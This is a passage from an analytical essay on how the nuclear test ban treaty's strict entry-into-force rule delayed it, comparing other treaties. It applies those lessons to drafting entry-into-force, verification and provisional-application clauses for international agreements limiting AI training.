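Johnson's argument has a similar problem with the NPT, which she cites as a model of flexibility. That treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and any 40 other states. Under the same rule, the CTBT would still need the US Senate's approval to enter into force. Her argument works only for a rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which named no states.

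Ramaker's formula would probably have brought the treaty into force, though less smoothly than the table suggests. By 24 September 2001, five years after the treaty opened for signature, 81 states had ratified it. They included Britain and Russia, which had rejected the formula, and either could have blocked automatic entry into force by asking for a conference. If all 81 states had voted at that conference, 54 votes would have been enough to bring the treaty into force. Britain and Russia could then have deferred their own membership, which would have left France as the only nuclear-armed party.

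Austria's proposal for provisional application would have given governments a chance even earlier. It allowed a conference two years after the first ratification, which was Fiji's, 16 days after the treaty opened for signature. Ratifying states could therefore have met from 10 October 1998, when there were 21 of them, including France and the United Kingdom. It is unclear whether 21 states would have paid for a worldwide monitoring network.

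### How far the dates can be trusted

The ratification dates reflect decisions made under the actual rule, when governments knew the treaty would not bind them until all 44 required states had ratified. Some might have held back if their ratification could have helped bring the treaty into force sooner.

Russia might well have waited to ratify if the threshold had been 65 ratifications. It ratified on 30 June 2000, eight months after the US Senate rejected the treaty. Under a threshold of 65, it would have been accepting a ban that could bind it within a year and leave the United States free to test. Russia's later conduct suggests this would have mattered, since it revoked its ratification in 2023 to have the same status as the United States. Britain and France ratified together in April 1998, before the Senate vote, but they too might have preferred to see what the United States did first.

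If all three were left out of the count, the sixty-fifth ratification would have been Kenya's, on 30 November 2000, and the treaty would have entered into force on 29 May 2001, only ten weeks later than in the table. But it would have started without any nuclear-armed states as members.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments had an incentive to be among the first 65 to ratify, because those states would fill the early posts and make the early decisions. A similar incentive might have led some states to ratify the test ban earlier. The actual rule gave early ratifiers no advantage except a full say at the Article XIV conferences.

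It is also unclear whether China, Russia and Britain would have accepted a looser rule in 1996. If one of them had walked away, there might have been no treaty text to ratify, or a text with one fewer nuclear power behind it. China's ambassador never described the strict rule as a condition for joining, and the unconfirmed Russian memo suggests Moscow was flexible. This suggests a looser rule might have been accepted, but it is weak evidence of what all three governments would have done.

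### How other treaties fared

The usual comparison is with treaties that set a lower bar. The table gives six of them.

| Treaty | What it needed | Time from opening to entry into force | What key states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The three states that negotiated it | 2 months | China and France never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three nuclear powers and any 40 others | 20 months | China and France joined in 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan never did |
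| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | 4 years, 3 months | The United States joined just before the start and Russia just after; Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialized states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 6 years, 11 months | The United States never ratified; Australia did in 2007; Canada withdrew in 2012 |
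| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 6 months | China and the United States joined before the start; the United States has since left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | 3 years, 4 months | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

All six treaties in the table are in force, which supports the claim that the CTBT's rule is what keeps it from entering into force. The table gives much weaker support to Johnson's further claim that outsiders join once a treaty is in force. Some did join, but they usually had little to give up.

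China and France, which eventually joined the NPT, are her best examples. But the NPT recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states and lets them keep their arsenals, at least until they negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan would have had to give up the option of nuclear weapons, and after more than half a century they still have not joined. For China and the United States, the test ban falls somewhere between these two cases, since they would keep their weapons but lose the right to test them.

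The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a treaty's approaching entry into force changing a vote. The Clinton administration told the Senate that the United States would lose important posts and a say in decisions if the convention took effect without it. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Johnson concludes that flexible rules may create more pressure than rigid ones.

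The test ban gave the administration no such argument in October 1999, because the organization could not start until the United States joined. With Japan's threshold of 30, the treaty would have been in force for four weeks when the Senate voted. That might have persuaded some senators, but the treaty needed 19 more votes. The United States was also already destroying its chemical weapons when the Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas it intended to keep its nuclear weapons, and the senators' main worry was whether it could do so without testing.

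The Kyoto Protocol falls between the two extremes. Its emissions threshold allowed it to enter into force without the United States, which had about 36 per cent of the relevant emissions, but not without both the United States and Russia, which had about 17 per cent. Once President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia had a veto. Russia obtained the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization in return for ratifying, which it did in 2004. The protocol then entered into force without the United States.

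The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly because the two largest emitters joined at the same time, in September 2016. When the United States later left, the agreement stayed in force for everyone else. A treaty in force normally survives the loss of a member, even if it no longer meets its original threshold. The CTBT lacks this protection because it has not entered into force, and Russia's revocation of its ratification in 2023 moved it further from doing so.

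### What a treaty without the United States and China would have been worth

The 2017 prohibition treaty seems to support the British position. It has been in force since January 2021 but binds no state that has nuclear weapons. A test ban limited to states that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT would have had much the same problem.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty better shows how a ban can affect states that haven't joined it. France kept testing in the atmosphere after 1963, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice over fallout in the Pacific. As Johnson recounts, they argued that so many states had accepted the 1963 treaty that its ban had become customary law, which would bind France too. The court never decided the point, because France declared that it would stop its atmospheric tests and the judges ruled that the declaration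 was binding. France moved its tests underground, and China did the same after its last atmospheric test in 1980.

So two states outside the treaty changed their behaviour without joining it, one after 11 years and the other after 17. The treaty was only part of the reason, since fallout gave their neighbours a strong grievance that underground tests do not. Still, governments challenging India or Pakistan today would have a stronger case for a ban under customary international law if some 170 states were legally bound by the CTBT.

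A test ban in force from 2001 would also have differed from the prohibition treaty if France, Russia and the United Kingdom had kept their ratifications, because three of the five recognized nuclear powers would have been under a binding ban and open to inspection. If the three had waited for the United States to ratify, the treaty would have been symbolic.

An early start would also have had a drawback that Johnson does not consider. By 19 March 2001, at least 142 states had signed the treaty and 75 had ratified it. Starting then would have left at least 67 signatories outside the organization that replaced the Preparatory Commission, including China and the United States, its largest prospective contributor.

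They could have joined later, and many did ratify in the following years. But the network's first stations had been certified only in 2000. The new Bush administration, which disliked the treaty, would have had to decide whether to fund an organization in which it had no vote, and whether to send that organization data from American stations. It might have done both, since it wanted the information. Whatever its other effects, the strict rule meant that the administration did not face that decision while the network was still new and vulnerable.

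### What the holdout states are waiting for

Whether a looser rule would have brought in the remaining states depends on why they stayed out. The fullest short survey of their positions is the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010). It predates Russia's revocation, and some positions may have shifted since. The table combines the survey with declarations governments made when signing and with later statements.

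| Holdout state | Stated reason or main obstacle | Whom or what it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senators doubted verification and wanted to keep the option of testing | 67 votes in the Senate |
| China | Supports the treaty in principle, but insists on keeping its weapons safe and effective while others rely on theirs | The United States |
| Russia | Wants the same status as the United States | The United States |
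| India | No timetable for nuclear disarmament; objects to Article XIV | The United States and China |
| Pakistan | Will not be bound before India | India |
| Israel | The regional situation and the timing | Its neighbours |
| Egypt | Links the treaty to a comprehensive peace in the Middle East | Israel |
| Iran | The treaty falls short of disarmament; objects to Israel's regional group | Regional security |
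| North Korea | No clear condition | Possibly a peace treaty with the United States and South Korea |

As the last column shows, the nine refusals stem from three problems: the US Senate, the Middle East and North Korea. China and Russia base their positions on what the United States does, India on what the United States and China do, and Pakistan on what India does.

That chain may be weaker than it looks. A country can promise to follow another without having to do anything until the other acts. The evidence that India would follow is a remark by its leader, Manmohan Singh, at the end of 2009 and a pledge in the late 1990s not to be among the last few states preventing the treaty from taking effect. In 1998, however, India said it would sign only if the United States offered a schedule for eliminating its nuclear weapons. The Center also wanted the Obama administration to press for ratification,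 which gave it a reason to rate the effect of American ratification highly. Its judgment that China was "very likely" to follow is more persuasive, because Carlson and others share it.

In the United States, the treaty's opponents in 1999 argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that the American arsenal might not stay reliable without testing. They also doubted that anyone would enforce the treaty or that it would do much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Five days before the vote, the leaders of France, Britain and Germany publicly urged the Senate to ratify. Johnson found the attack on verification surprising, since American negotiators had obtained everything they considered essential. None of these objections was about which other states had to ratify, so a different Article XIV would not have answered them.

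The declaration China made when it signed reads like the position of a government keeping its options open. China said it was ready to promote ratification and entry into force, and that as long as other states had huge arsenals and policies of first use, its supreme national interests required it to ensure the "safety, reliability and effectiveness" of its own weapons. It also warned against using verification as a cover for espionage.

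Iran and Israel disagree about the treaty's regional groups for electing the Executive Council, which have nothing to do with Article XIV. The treaty puts Israel in a group with Iran, the region's Arab states and South Asian states. When Iran signed, it called this a "politically-motivated aberration" and predicted that the group's members would find it very hard to form the Council. Israel replied in January 1997 that the objection had no legal basis and contained a threat. Lebanon later made the same complaint but still ratified in 2008, so the grievance does not by itself prevent a government from joining.

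India is the only holdout that gives the entry-into-force rule as one of its reasons, and it had rejected the treaty on disarmament grounds before the list of 44 states existed.

A looser rule could have made some of these governments more cautious. Under the present rule, China could ratify tomorrow and remain free to test until the United States had ratified too. Had the treaty entered into force in 2001, a Chinese ratification would have bound China 30 days later, whatever the Senate did. The same applies to Pakistan and India. Since these governments refuse to ratify first even when doing so would leave them free to test, they would hardly have been more willing under a rule that bound them.

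On the other hand, the Senate would have faced a working organization that took decisions without the United States, which might have mattered over 25 years and several changes of majority. The looser rule would therefore have put more pressure on the United States, but also given China, India and Pakistan more reason to wait for someone else. Most of the others are watching the United States, so the added pressure could have outweighed the added reason to wait, but only if the Senate had given in. It has never given in to such pressure on Kyoto or the law of the sea, where both treaties have operated for decades without American ratification.

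### Whether the working system removed the pressure to ratify

Ichimasa wrote when many signatories were behind on their dues to the Preparatory Commission. In December 2007 more than 60 had lost their votes for not paying, and the Commission had collected about 74 per cent of that year's dues. The United States had been in arrears since 2005 and had lost its vote twice. Signatories in arrears kept their access to the data. Ichimasa feared that governments that paid would grow tired of supporting those that did not, and that the network would decay along with the will to finish the treaty.

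He was wrong about the network, which has grown from about 70 per cent of its planned stations to more than 90 per cent. He looks closer to right about the will to bring the treaty into force. Of the 44 listed states, only Colombia and Indonesia have ratified since he wrote, and Colombia did so within three weeks.

The argument has some plausible support. In a 2016 passage quoted by Carlson, the Security Council praised the monitoring system as a contribution to regional stability "even absent entry into force of the Treaty". A senator who hears that the system already works has less reason to think his vote matters. Carlson reports another view, that the United States cannot keep taking the data indefinitely while refusing to ratify, but it has managed to do so, legally and politically, for a quarter of a century.

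But provisional operation cannot have caused the American and Chinese refusals to ratify, because they came before it. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, before any monitoring station had been certified. By then China had signed and decided not to ratify before the United States did. Provisional operation may, however, have made these refusals more comfortable to maintain.

India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty, so they have no right to the monitoring data. If the other six states had not ratified because they already receive the data, these three should have shown at least some interest in signing to get it, and they have shown none. India and Pakistan have their own seismic stations, and governments whose security policy depends on nuclear weapons will not change it for access to monitoring data.

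The data seem to have encouraged states outside the list to join the treaty. Thailand ratified in 2018 after reaching an agreement to receive tsunami data from the network. Cuba signed and ratified on the same day in February 2021, after one of its ministers had pointed to the system's value for earthquake warnings. Both countries could have received the data by signing the treaty without ratifying it.

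The provisional organization's annual bills do seem to have delayed one ratification. Colombia, one of the 44, took more than 11 years to ratify, partly because its constitution made it difficult to pay for an organization whose treaty was not in force. When it ratified in January 2008, it declared that its financial obligations under the treaty would not fall due until entry into force.

Cutting off the data would be a poor way to restore pressure to ratify. The signatories that have not ratified host some of the most valuable stations, including 39 in the United States and 32 in Russia, and they could respond by withholding those stations' data. The Commission would be giving up much of a working network in the hope of influencing decisions that, judging by the stated reasons, have little to do with data.

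### What the rule did cost

Of the rule's possible effects, the delay in the treaty's entry into force has the strongest evidence. If 65 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would almost certainly have been in force by the middle of 2001, with or without the nuclear powers, and 179 states could now be parties. This would have changed little for most of them, because the NPT already forbids them to test. It would have mattered more for Britain and France, whose only treaty-based duty not to test underground now rests on the disputed terms of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

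The looser rule's effect might have been greatest for Russia. If Russia had ratified in 2000 under that rule, it would have been fully bound from 2001. In 2023 it would have had to withdraw under Article IX, and stay under the ban for another six months, instead of just revoking its ratification. The treaty would have stayed in force for its other parties. But this assumes that Russia would have accepted the ban before the United States did, which is the least certain step in the counterfactual.

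The United States, China and the other states that never ratified would have been free of the treaty's obligations under any rule that let it enter into force, so the 44-state rule is not the reason they are free of them. Carlson raises a less direct harm, that signatories might one day use the long delay as a pretext for renouncing the treaty, though none has yet done so.

The rule also prevented inspections, but only on the territory of states that would have been parties. China had not ratified the treaty, so the rule did not prevent an inspection of the alleged Chinese test of June 2020.

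Russia is again the case where the rule may have mattered. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting very small nuclear tests on Novaya Zemlya. If Russia had been a party, Britain or France could have requested an inspection, but they would probably not have won the 30 Council votes they needed, because the monitoring network had detected nothing unusual. A better example is from that August, when Russian stations stopped sending data after the Nyonoksa explosion. As a party, Russia would have owed the other parties an explanation.

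Little evidence connects the rule to the tests that states have carried out since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, when only 13 states had ratified the treaty, so it would not have been in force under any of the numerical rules in the table. Even if it had been, it could not have bound India or Pakistan, which had not signed it. North Korea, which conducted the other six tests, has never signed it either.

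Some Indian leaders wanted to test before the rule took shape. Prime Minister Rao had already prepared tests and called them off by then, and the BJP government reportedly decided to go ahead with them 12 days before Ramaker issued his first list. The best argument for a link between the rule and the tests is that pressuring India strengthened the politicians who wanted to test, and Perkovich's warning about Indian politics did come true. The rule may have made it easier to present the 1998 tests as defiance.

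China set off its last announced nuclear explosion on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day, two months before the treaty opened for signature. During the talks, its ambassador, Sha Zukang, had said that China would stop testing "once a CTBT has entered into force", and some delegates suspected that it wanted a strict rule so that it could keep testing until then. Had China held to that position, it could still be testing lawfully today, because the treaty is still not in force.

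## Entry-into-force rules for agreements on AI

The first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024. It is still not in force, although its entry-into-force rule is far easier to meet than the CTBT's. Researchers have also published draft treaties that would limit the most powerful AI systems, but have paid little attention to how such a treaty would enter into force.

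### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence commits members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how powerful AI systems may become.

According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify its AI convention, including at least three of the organization's member states. No single government can therefore block it by refusing to ratify. Once the requirement is met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

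The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The convention requires five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Only the EU, which is not a member state, has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, and any four of them could bring it into force within months by ratifying.

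About two years after opening for signature, the CTBT had 21 ratifications under one of the strictest entry-into-force rules ever written, while the AI convention had only one ratification under an easy rule. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the CTBT's early ratifiers had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons and had little to change at home. Still, an easy rule is not enough to bring in ratifications.

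Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, suggests why governments might sign the convention without ratifying it. A government that signs can claim credit for supporting AI rules, while ratification may require a parliamentary vote, legal reviews and new laws. Entry into force would also create a Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor its members but could not punish anyone.

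If the second reason is right, the easy entry-into-force rule may itself be slowing ratification, because each new ratification brings real obligations closer. States that ratified the CTBT early did not face that prospect.

### Draft treaties on advanced AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a treaty of 15 articles. It would ban the use of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work, to train an AI system. Members would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring.

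Under the MIRI team's draft treaty, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council and decide by consensus. The team writes that no agreement would be viable without both countries. But none of the draft's 15 articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, and the draft has no provision for a waiver, provisional application or a preparatory body.

Several of the draft treaty's deadlines nevertheless run from the day it enters into force. Members would have 120 days from then to submit registers of their chips, and the first review would come after three years. The council could not work without the United States and China, so presumably both would have to join first. The draft does not specify whether their two ratifications would be enough.

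The omission is understandable in a text meant as an example for governments to negotiate over. An appendix describes six stages, beginning with a joint US–Chinese declaration and reaching a formal treaty in the fourth. The MIRI team calls this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. It covers the politics of reaching a treaty but not the missing legal rule.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft with the same limit of 10²⁴ operations, does include an entry-into-force rule. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. This is much looser than anything governments proposed in the test ban talks, where the lowest threshold was Japan's 30. Under Miotti's rule, two countries with no advanced AI industry could bring the treaty into force and bind only themselves.

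Miotti's draft also has no provision for a waiver or provisional application, though a treaty that needs only two ratifications hardly requires them. The lack of a preparatory body matters more, because the treaty could take effect with no organization to verify compliance. Members would only promise to negotiate in good faith about an international agency.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a limit on AI should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, and proposes no entry-into-force rule. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

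These papers draw little on the CTBT. The MIRI team cites the treaty's Article IV as one of several precedents for a promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites and sensors. Miotti's main models are the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Finke surveys how eight arms control and environmental agreements end, but the CTBT is not one of them. The lessons from Article XIV below are therefore inferences from the test ban's history, not proposals from these papers.

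### How AI differs from nuclear testing

A thirty-year delay would harm a limit on AI more than it has harmed the test ban. A ban on all nuclear explosions covers the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1996, but a computing limit becomes less restrictive over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year.

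The Chemical Weapons Convention took a little over four years to enter into force. If an AI treaty took as long, and the computing needed for a given system kept falling at its recent rate, the amount needed would fall about a hundredfold before the treaty took effect. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow systems that need about 10²⁶ today. The MIRI draft would restrict research to slow this decline, but those restrictions would also begin only when the treaty entered into force.

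A long wait also gives developers a reason to finish their largest training runs before the limit applies, much as China carried out a last nuclear test shortly before the CTBT opened for signature. But a trained AI system can be copied and used for years. The MIRI draft would let people keep using systems trained before it took effect and would cap only further training on them.

AI training is also much harder for outsiders to observe. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and stations in other countries can record it whether or not the testing state cooperates. There is no established equivalent for detecting AI training. The MIRI team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. It is unsure whether they could find one with the power of 1,000, and expects real difficulty below 100. The team concludes that, with current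 technology, inspectors would need physical access to a data centre to tell whether its chips are training a new system or running an old one.

Governments have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian commentary in The Tribune, points out that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

The arrangement that has made the test ban's long wait tolerable would work less well for AI. Governments could stop nuclear testing voluntarily while a monitoring network run from Vienna checked for cheating. If they voluntarily stopped training powerful AI systems, a provisional organization with no right to enter data centres could tell them much less about whether their rivals had stopped too.

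Governments carry out nuclear tests and can stop by giving orders to their own laboratories. But private companies train many of the most advanced AI systems, so a government will usually need laws or licences to control them if it is to comply with a treaty. Even a simple exchange of warnings would require domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

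The United States and China host most frontier AI development, so an AI treaty could begin with far fewer indispensable members than the CTBT's 44, which makes the drafters' task easier.

### A short list or a long one

The 44-state list gave a veto to 35 countries that had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and two of them, Egypt and Iran, have still not ratified. An AI treaty could avoid such needless vetoes by naming only states whose absence would defeat its purpose.

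At present, the list of states that must ratify an AI agreement would have to include the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident the other is also constrained. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

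A shorter list would not have brought the test ban into force, since most nuclear-armed states are among the holdouts. An agreement with only two states on its list could be blocked the same way. Shortening the list helps most when the states left on it want the treaty.

The best argument for a longer list is that the United States and China cannot maintain the limit by themselves. The MIRI team expects that if both stopped and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would reach the same point, probably within a couple of years. Other countries also control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of specialized memory.

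A list of two countries would also cause resentment, as the proposed list of eight did in 1996. The Tribune makes the related complaint that Washington and Beijing have built "a private room for themselves" on AI. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the EU called for common standards and suggested a UN body to verify them, but neither the United States nor China signed.

Taiwan poses a problem that the test ban's drafters did not face. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, but China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan on a list of states that must ratify. The MIRI team suggests copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI would bring Taiwan's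 chip factories under the rules without making its ratification a condition for entry into force.

The emissions thresholds of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement suggest a middle course. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States and China, and by enough other states to account for a set share of computing capacity.

### A fixed list or one that changes

The list of states in Annex 2 dates from 1996, and a list of AI powers would go out of date much faster. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months. A country with enough money and chips could become a serious AI developer while the listed governments were still asking their parliaments to ratify the agreement.

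One advantage of a fixed list is that every government knows which states must ratify. If states can add names, an opponent can delay the treaty by proposing another. If the list depends on facts that governments control, a reluctant state may be able to remove itself, as India tried to do in 1996 by withdrawing its monitoring stations. A list based on computing capacity would have the same weakness if governments supplied all the figures.

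The treaty could reduce both risks by setting a formula for the list and fixed dates for updating it, perhaps once a year. The figures for the formula could come partly from chipmakers' sales records, which the MIRI team already wants to use to locate chips. A government that disliked the result could dispute the measurements but could not simply add or remove a name.

The power to update the list would have to exist before the treaty entered into force. So would the power to lower the computing limit, because a fixed limit would restrain less each year that entry into force was delayed. Both drafts allow their limits to be changed, but only after entry into force. Miotti's draft schedules the first review of the threshold for a year after the treaty takes effect, and the MIRI draft leaves changes to a technical body run by the members. Signatories of an AI treaty would need an interim way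 to lower the limit, or their parliaments might ratify one that no longer restrained much.

This also has a drawback, because a parliament that approves a limit of 10²⁴ operations may object if diplomats later reduce it to 10²³ without another vote. The treaty could include a schedule of reductions, which parliaments would approve with the rest of the text, but progress may not match the schedule.

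### A waiver or a second threshold

Ramaker's proposal to lower the threshold after five years would probably have brought the CTBT into force. The American waiver would not have, because it could not excuse any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. A waiver helps only if it can excuse the states that stay out.

That is a problem for a limit on AI, because the states most likely to block the treaty may also be the ones it needs. Britain's objection to a test ban without the key states is stronger for AI, since a test ban can still discourage testing by states that have not joined. A computing limit that bound China but not the United States would mainly widen the American lead, so China would have no reason to accept it.

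A second threshold could instead bring part of the treaty into effect. If the United States or China had not ratified after two years, the other ratifying states could begin to register their chips, report incidents and inspect each other's data centres. The limit on training would still take effect only after both powers had ratified. Registers and inspections are of some use even among a few countries, and the members would gain experience in running them.

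One objection is that governments might settle for the lesser arrangement, as they did for decades with GATT. Working reporting rules might make the missing limit seem less urgent, but without the lesser arrangement there may be no rules at all.

The length of the wait is hard to choose. Five years, as in Ramaker's formula, seems too long for a technology that changes this quickly. Two years may give parliaments too little time, judging by the single ratification of the Council of Europe's convention. The states could at least make the second stage start automatically unless a large majority stopped it, so that inaction would favour the treaty and not, as under Article XIV, the holdouts.

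### Provisional application in the text

The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the CTBT's uncertainty over who must agree to provisional application by including a clause that lets each signatory apply certain articles from the day it signs.

Such a clause would be most useful against a rush to train large systems before the limit takes effect. Signatories could promise not to start any training run above the limit while they waited for the others to ratify. They could also submit their chip registers early, so that the treaty's organization would have a baseline when it opened.

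The United States objected in 1996 that inspections would depend on the suspected state's cooperation, and that objection still has force. It mattered less for the test ban's monitoring, which can record an explosion from far away. For AI, the objection applies to almost the whole system of verification because the evidence is inside the data centre.

Provisional application can also end suddenly. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, a state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, unless the treaty provides otherwise. An AI treaty should probably require advance notice, and a state applying it provisionally could reasonably give the same notice as a full member. For withdrawal from a treaty in force, Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members have time to respond if an outsider starts building a large data centre. Miotti's draft requires six months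 and the MIRI draft twelve.

Legislatures may also resist. Americans who object to a president's signature limiting nuclear testing would have more reason to object to a signature that stopped private companies from training AI systems. Many governments would need a new law to impose such a limit anyway, and a parliament willing to pass one might as well ratify the treaty.

Chip reporting suits provisional application better than the training limit does. A government can usually report on its own chips without much new law, and it loses little if another country later drops out. A voluntary pause in training is much riskier for a government that expects its rivals to keep training. A pause might work between the United States and China if both began on the same day and admitted each other's inspectors, but that would already require most of what the treaty is meant to achieve.

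### A preparatory body that must end or reward ratifiers

The CTBT's Preparatory Commission has no end date and gives the same data to all signatories. There is only weak evidence that the Commission's success has removed the pressure to ratify, but if it has, both features look like mistakes.

A firm end date could also have caused serious problems. A ten-year limit on the Commission would have expired in November 2006, a few weeks after its stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test. The signatories would no doubt have extended it, but they would have had to negotiate the extension while some of them were behind on their dues.

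A better rule for AI might be to give the provisional organization a mandate that expires unless a majority of members renews it every few years. Governments would have to explain regularly why the treaty was not in force and whether the organization's work still made sense. No single government could shut the organization down, because renewal would need only a majority. Regular renewal would make it harder to recruit staff and plan long projects, though the test ban organization's staff in Vienna already work on fixed-term contracts.

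The members could also reserve some benefits for states that had ratified, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with its early posts. An AI treaty could offer a more valuable benefit, access to AI chips. The MIRI draft would let members trade chips under supervision, while sales to countries outside the treaty would face a "presumption of denial", so a country that wanted large data centres would have a strong reason to join. These terms would apply only once the treaty was in force, but chip-exporting governments could start earlier by giving preference to states that had ratified.

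However, this puts the most pressure on the wrong countries. It might persuade a medium-sized economy that imports all its chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and its effect on China would shrink as China's own chip industry grows.

A treaty organization that gave chips to ratifiers might even put China off. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asked about the agreement, a Chinese spokesperson said her country opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Beijing could see the treaty organization as an extension of that group, especially if China had not yet joined.

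An AI preparatory body would also have to test its methods inside working data centres, many of them private. The Commission in Vienna did not face this problem, because it could build most of its network in countries that agreed to host stations, and those stations could still record explosions in countries that refused. If the United States and China kept an AI body out, it could develop verification tools elsewhere but could monitor little where monitoring mattered most. An early commitment to allow these tests would therefore be more useful than a deadline for closing the organization.

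### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an invented illustration that combines several of these choices:

1. A limit on computing for AI training takes effect 90 days after ratification by the United States, China, and other states that together hold at least 60 per cent of the remaining computing capacity.
2. A technical panel measures each state's capacity on the day the treaty opens for signature.
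3. Two years after that day, the states that have ratified review the clause, whether or not the treaty is in force.

The third part sets the review date by counting from the day the treaty opens for signature. In the MIRI draft, the review comes three years after entry into force, so it would never happen if the treaty never took effect.

The United States and China can each block the treaty by refusing to ratify. For the other states, the required share of capacity determines which of them can block it. Suppose that, of the capacity outside the two powers, State A has 30 per cent, B has 20, C has 15, D and E have 10 each, and a group of small states has the remaining 15. If the treaty requires 60 per cent of this capacity, states that together hold more than 40 per cent can block it by staying out.

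The table shows the effect of raising the requirement. The last column assumes that A, B, C, D, E and the group of small states, which acts as one, each have an 80 per cent chance of ratifying and decide independently of one another.

| Share required | Easiest way for the other states to block it | Chance that enough of them ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A refuses together with B or C | 87% |
| 75% | A refuses alone | 67% |
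| 90% | A, B or C refuses alone | 39% |
| 100% | Any state refuses | 26% |

At 60 per cent, no state other than the United States and China has a veto. At 90 per cent, A, B and C in effect become indispensable too, even though the clause does not name them. Drafters who choose a high share to make the treaty more effective could end up with something close to Annex 2.

Most of the uncertainty still comes from the two named powers. If each were 50 per cent likely to ratify and they decided independently, the chance of both ratifying would be 25 per cent. The 60 per cent condition would reduce the treaty's chance of taking effect to about 22 per cent. If each ratified only together with the other, as Floyd has suggested for the test ban, that chance could rise to about 44 per cent. An agreement between the two powers on timing would therefore raise the chance far more than lowering the share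 required of the other states.

The clause measures capacity on the day the treaty opens, which removes an incentive for states to build more in order to block the treaty. Suppose State A doubled its capacity after that day while nobody else built anything. It would then hold 60 of 130 units, or about 46 per cent, and could block the treaty alone if the panel used current figures. The opening-day figures would gradually go out of date, so the ratifying states could have the panel measure again at the two-year review.

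Drafters would also have to decide which country a data centre's capacity counts towards. If an American company builds one in the Gulf, the chips and their owner are in different countries. Counting by location makes sense for inspections, because the host government controls access to the building. But the United States might then use its companies and export licences to influence whether the share condition was met. China might reasonably worry that American partners could hold back their ratifications whenever the United States had doubts about the agreement.

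If China and enough other states ratified but the United States refused, the treaty would not take effect, and China would remain free to train systems of any size. An American refusal is easy to imagine, since President Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the two-year review, the ratifying states could waive the American ratification, but China would probably vote against a limit that left its main rival unrestricted.

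If China refused instead, the legal result would be the same. The United States would have even less reason to start without China, because Finke estimates the American lead at about seven months, and a pause could use up most of it. The two governments could still work together without a treaty. They began to do so in 2026 with an AI dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents, which was not yet operating in mid-November.

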